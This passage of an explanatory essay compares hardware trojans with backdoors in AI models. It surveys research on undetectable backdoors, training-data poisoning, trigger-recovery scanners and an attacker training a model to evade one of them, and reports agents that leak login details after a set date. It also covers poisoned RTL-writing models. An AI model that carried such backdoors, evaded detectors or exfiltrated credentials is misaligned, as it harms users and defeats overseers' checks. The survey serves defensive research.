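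The other explanation is that trojans exist and nobody finds them. How much an absence of findings means depends on how likely a search was to succeed. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability *p* that a chip model contains a trojan, and checks it with a method that would detect the trojan with probability *q*. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

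If the probability of a trojan is 10% before testing, passing a check that catches 90% of trojans lowers it to 1.1%, while passing one that catches 1% lowers it only to 9.9%. Ordinary tests are probably closer to the second check for a well-designed trojan, so the billions of chips that have passed them are very weak evidence that such trojans are absent.

If detection is weak, findings should rise with the effort spent looking. The first confirmed case would probably come from a leak, a defector or a captured attack rather than routine testing, and it might involve a chip that had been in use for years. The undocumented functions give this reading some support, since they went unnoticed for between 4 and 17 years even though nobody had designed them to evade published detection methods. The history of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, also supports it. The CIA and West German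 intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold weakened machines to other governments for decades. There had been suspicions, but the full story came out only in 2020, from the agencies' own internal histories. The case shows that states will subvert a product at the design stage and can keep it quiet. It is not evidence that they have done so in silicon, because the weakness was in the encryption method rather than a hidden circuit.

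The record is better evidence about criminals than about states. Theft victims notice that their money is gone, and when investigators have traced thefts to hardware, they have found implants and swapped chips. An intelligence agency that uses a trojan sparingly causes no such obvious loss. Silicon trojans are therefore probably not a common tool of crime, but the number in government use could be zero or considerable.

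Inspecting randomly chosen chip models could help estimate how many contain trojans. If inspectors examined *M* models, had a probability *q* of noticing a trojan in each infected one, and found none, they could be 95% confident that the infected share was below about 3/(*Mq*). For 300 models and a 50% chance of detection, that is 2%. The inspectors would need the chips' layouts, which companies rarely share. They would also have to publish their results, and a company that finds a trojan in its own product, or a government that finds one in its weapons, has strong reasons to keep quiet.

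## Does the same limit apply to testing AI systems?

The buyer of a trained AI model is in much the same position as the buyer of a chip, because someone else made the product and it may react to an input that no test includes. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an attacker who influences training can plant a hidden response in them. Machine-learning researchers call this a backdoor or an AI trojan, and they use the terms "trigger" and "payload" as chip researchers do.

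### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Two theorems in the paper show how the company could hide this ability.

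One theorem covers an examiner who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. It applies to any model, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Producing a valid signature requires the company's secret key, so no efficient examiner can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

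King and colleagues inferred from the number of possible inputs that tests would miss their processor's trigger. Here the same conclusion is a theorem, given the assumption. The signature check also protects the trigger better than a circuit that compares inputs with a stored value, because an inspector who finds that circuit can read the value, while one who finds the signature check in the weights knows that the model has a backdoor but still can't fire it.

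The other theorem gives the examiner the model's architecture, all its weights and the training data. If *h* is an honestly trained model, *h*′ is a backdoored one, and an examiner *A* outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then

|Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ *ε*(*n*)

for every efficient *A*, where *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the problem size *n*. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. It covers a method called random Fourier features, which draws the first layer of weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the method faithfully but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern.

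That guarantee is for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out a weakness in the lattice construction: someone without the key can find misleading inputs that work better than the key holder's. They built backdoored deeper networks that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish from honestly trained ones, but these networks must start with a fixed random layer that strongly compresses the input. Earlier work extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its methods far from practical. The theorems therefore rule out an efficient detector that works for every model, but leave open whether someone could find a backdoor in a particular commercial language model.

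An owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input with random noise added, then averaging the outputs so that an attacker's small changes have little effect. This fails if the attacker can change the input by much more than the noise does. The Columbia group's method of scrambling data before it enters an untrusted block works on a similar principle.

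### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without training it, because developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

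The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of those tokens, yet they worked as well as they did in the smallest models, which were trained on a twentieth as much text. This is strong evidence that more clean data does not dilute such an attack, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But gibberish is a simple payload, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

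*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add training examples is weaker than the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems. Suppose the attacker installs a trigger rule by training on examples marked as triggers and non-triggers. A defender with as many marked examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, as a cryptographic signature is, the attacker's training can't install it either. This argument doesn't apply to the company, which controls the random numbers or the model itself. It also doesn't apply to a chip's designer or foundry, which builds the trigger directly.

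Kaneko's result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, for instance from an attack that someone noticed, but it doesn't address how to find the first example.

### Recovering the trigger

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find and remove such backdoors. In January 2026, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues concluded in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described a scanner that recovers many simple triggers.

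Language models tend to memorise training text, and the scanner exploits this. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, and a backdoored model often repeats pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then ranks the recovered phrases by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the payload was insecure code, which varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

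Khilar reads triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which someone has adapted from an existing base model with further training. It measures how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because even two clean fine-tunes of the same base rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* across a few clean fine-tunes:

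*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*.

This resembles how Agrawal and colleagues fingerprint a batch of chips. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

Khilar then played the attacker by adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The method now missed every trigger, while the backdoors still worked every time and the models' normal accuracy didn't change. Each trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, so a better way of combining the scores might catch it. But an attacker could train against that method too, just as DeTrust redesigned circuit trojans to escape FANCI and VeriTrust.

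### How models differ from chips

Random testing misses rare triggers in models, as it does in chips. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 billion billion four-token sequences, roughly as many as the values of a 62-bit trigger. A circuit that compares 62 bits does not activate if one bit is wrong, but a model may respond to an incomplete trigger. Microsoft found that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. A tester could try every token in such a model with 49,152 prompts, but would still have to recognise the payload.

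How much this helps depends on the attacker. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, triggers that only resembled the real one mostly had no effect. Phrases with a related meaning may not work either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found phrases close to a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

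Time bombs are easier to test for in a model that learns the date from its input than in a chip, where testers can't set a hidden counter forward. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which AI agents behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year and then sent out login details. Standard benchmarks missed this, but a tester who suspected it could check by changing the date.

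Incomplete specifications are a worse problem for AI models than for circuits. AES has a public standard, but no document defines a model's right answer to every possible prompt. Any list of rules leaves some answers open, and a backdoor can hide in those answers, as a trojan can hide in behaviour that a circuit's specification doesn't cover.

A trusted reference helps in both fields, but the reference may itself be compromised. Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison. Khilar's method needs a trusted base model, and if someone poisoned that model's original training data, subtracting its weights would hide the backdoor. Hardware testers face the same problem when chips are made from the same altered masks, because none of those chips can serve as the clean reference, or golden chip.

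Copies of a model are much easier to check than copies of a chip. The weights are a file, so a buyer who receives it can use a checksum to confirm that two copies are identical, and examining one doesn't destroy it. This removes the sampling problem that limits chip inspection, but only for buyers who have the file. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't run Microsoft's scanner and has to trust that the provider is running the model that an examiner approved.

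An engineer can read a model's weights exactly and still not know what they do. A digital trojan consists of extra or altered gates, and an engineer who finds them can work out their function, but a backdoor in a model may not be a separate part that can be found. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger. It listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads, depending on the model, were on both lists, so the backdoor had reused components that the model needs for ordinary work.

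A chip's logic is fixed after manufacture. The owner of a model can still change its weights, but it is hard to know which ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off some internal features suppressed a backdoor, but that others detected the trigger without controlling the behaviour. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

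Intent is even harder to establish in models. TrojAI's researchers found "natural" trojans that nobody had planted. These arise because models learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger. Engineers designed the undocumented functions found in commercial chips, though possibly for innocent purposes, whereas a model can develop a hidden response that nobody chose. Proving that the developer was honest would therefore not show that the model has no triggers.

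### Proofs and the hardware that checks them

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling powerful AI through formal proof instead of testing. They don't expect to verify neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy". An AI system would write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets human-written rules, or prove that each action it recommends is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader family of such approaches and argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide these safety guarantees.

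Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a reliable chip to check proofs. This requirement is modest because an owner can repeat the check on processors from several makers, and an attacker would have to subvert all of them to get a false proof accepted.

The plan also needs processors that refuse to run any program without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this guarantee to a law of physics, but it would have to hold in the chip that an attacker wants to subvert. A proof about the chip's design would not cover a circuit like A2 that the foundry adds later. The H20 dispute also shows how little a maker can do to convince a distrustful buyer. Tegmark and Omohundro do, though, list AI processors, their factories and their supply chains among the first things to secure.

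A compromised processor can also defeat checks on a clean model. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the idea of attacking a model through the chip that runs it. *Evil from Within* (2023) demonstrated this on a commercial AI accelerator design from Xilinx, using a trojan that changes the model's parameters inside the hardware while it runs. The stored model is unchanged, so neither a checksum nor Khilar's method would find anything wrong.

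Critics of proof-based AI safety question the assumptions behind the proofs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes a system that combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. He objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that claims of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term deserve extreme scepticism. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes.

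A2 is a good example of what these critics fear, because a proof about zeros and ones leaves out its capacitor. The world model for an AI system would have to cover far more than a chip. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety, which means formally stating what is safe for a human body. In 2023, they thought the hard steps were writing the programs and proofs. AI systems have since become much better at both, so the critics' objection is now the main obstacle.

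The critics' point is weaker for narrow goals. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties such as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer. Such a property is easy to state, and proving it would be useful on its own.

### Chip designs written by language models

A trojan in a language model can lead to a hardware trojan when the model writes RTL. Design houses may use specialised RTL models obtained from outside, and *RTLGuard* (2026) examines how far they can trust these models. An attacker who poisons such a model's training can make it insert a trojan into the design whenever an engineer's request contains a certain phrase. The result is the same as if a malicious designer had inserted the trojan, even though the engineer is honest. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) notes that such a trojan may survive functional verification and be impossible to remove once the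 chip is made.

Both papers propose defences. *RTLGuard* retrains the suspect model with guidance from a second model, aiming to suppress the backdoor while preserving the suspect model's ability to write working RTL. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* intervenes while the model is writing. It leaves for future work attacks that hide the trigger in the functional requirements. A careful attacker would probably put the trigger there, because the model can't ignore that part of the request.

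An attacker can also use a language model directly to insert trojans into designs. *CITADEL* (2026) does this by guiding language models with a public catalogue of common weaknesses. These are research demonstrations, and none shows that a poisoned model has put a trojan into a commercial chip. Defenders use language models too, for example to find suspicious lines of RTL.

AI-written designs may also be harder for people to review. An engineer who found the 68 extra lines in the Illinois processor could ask a colleague why they were there. With AI-written code, there may be no colleague who knows, and the model's explanation is weak evidence if someone has poisoned the model. Few studies seem to have measured how well engineers review AI-written designs, so the size of this problem is unclear.

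The tests may have the same weakness as the design. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes how language models now automate both the RTL and the testbenches, the programs that run a design in simulation and check its outputs. A company that uses one model for both jobs loses independent tests, one of its few defences against a malicious designer.
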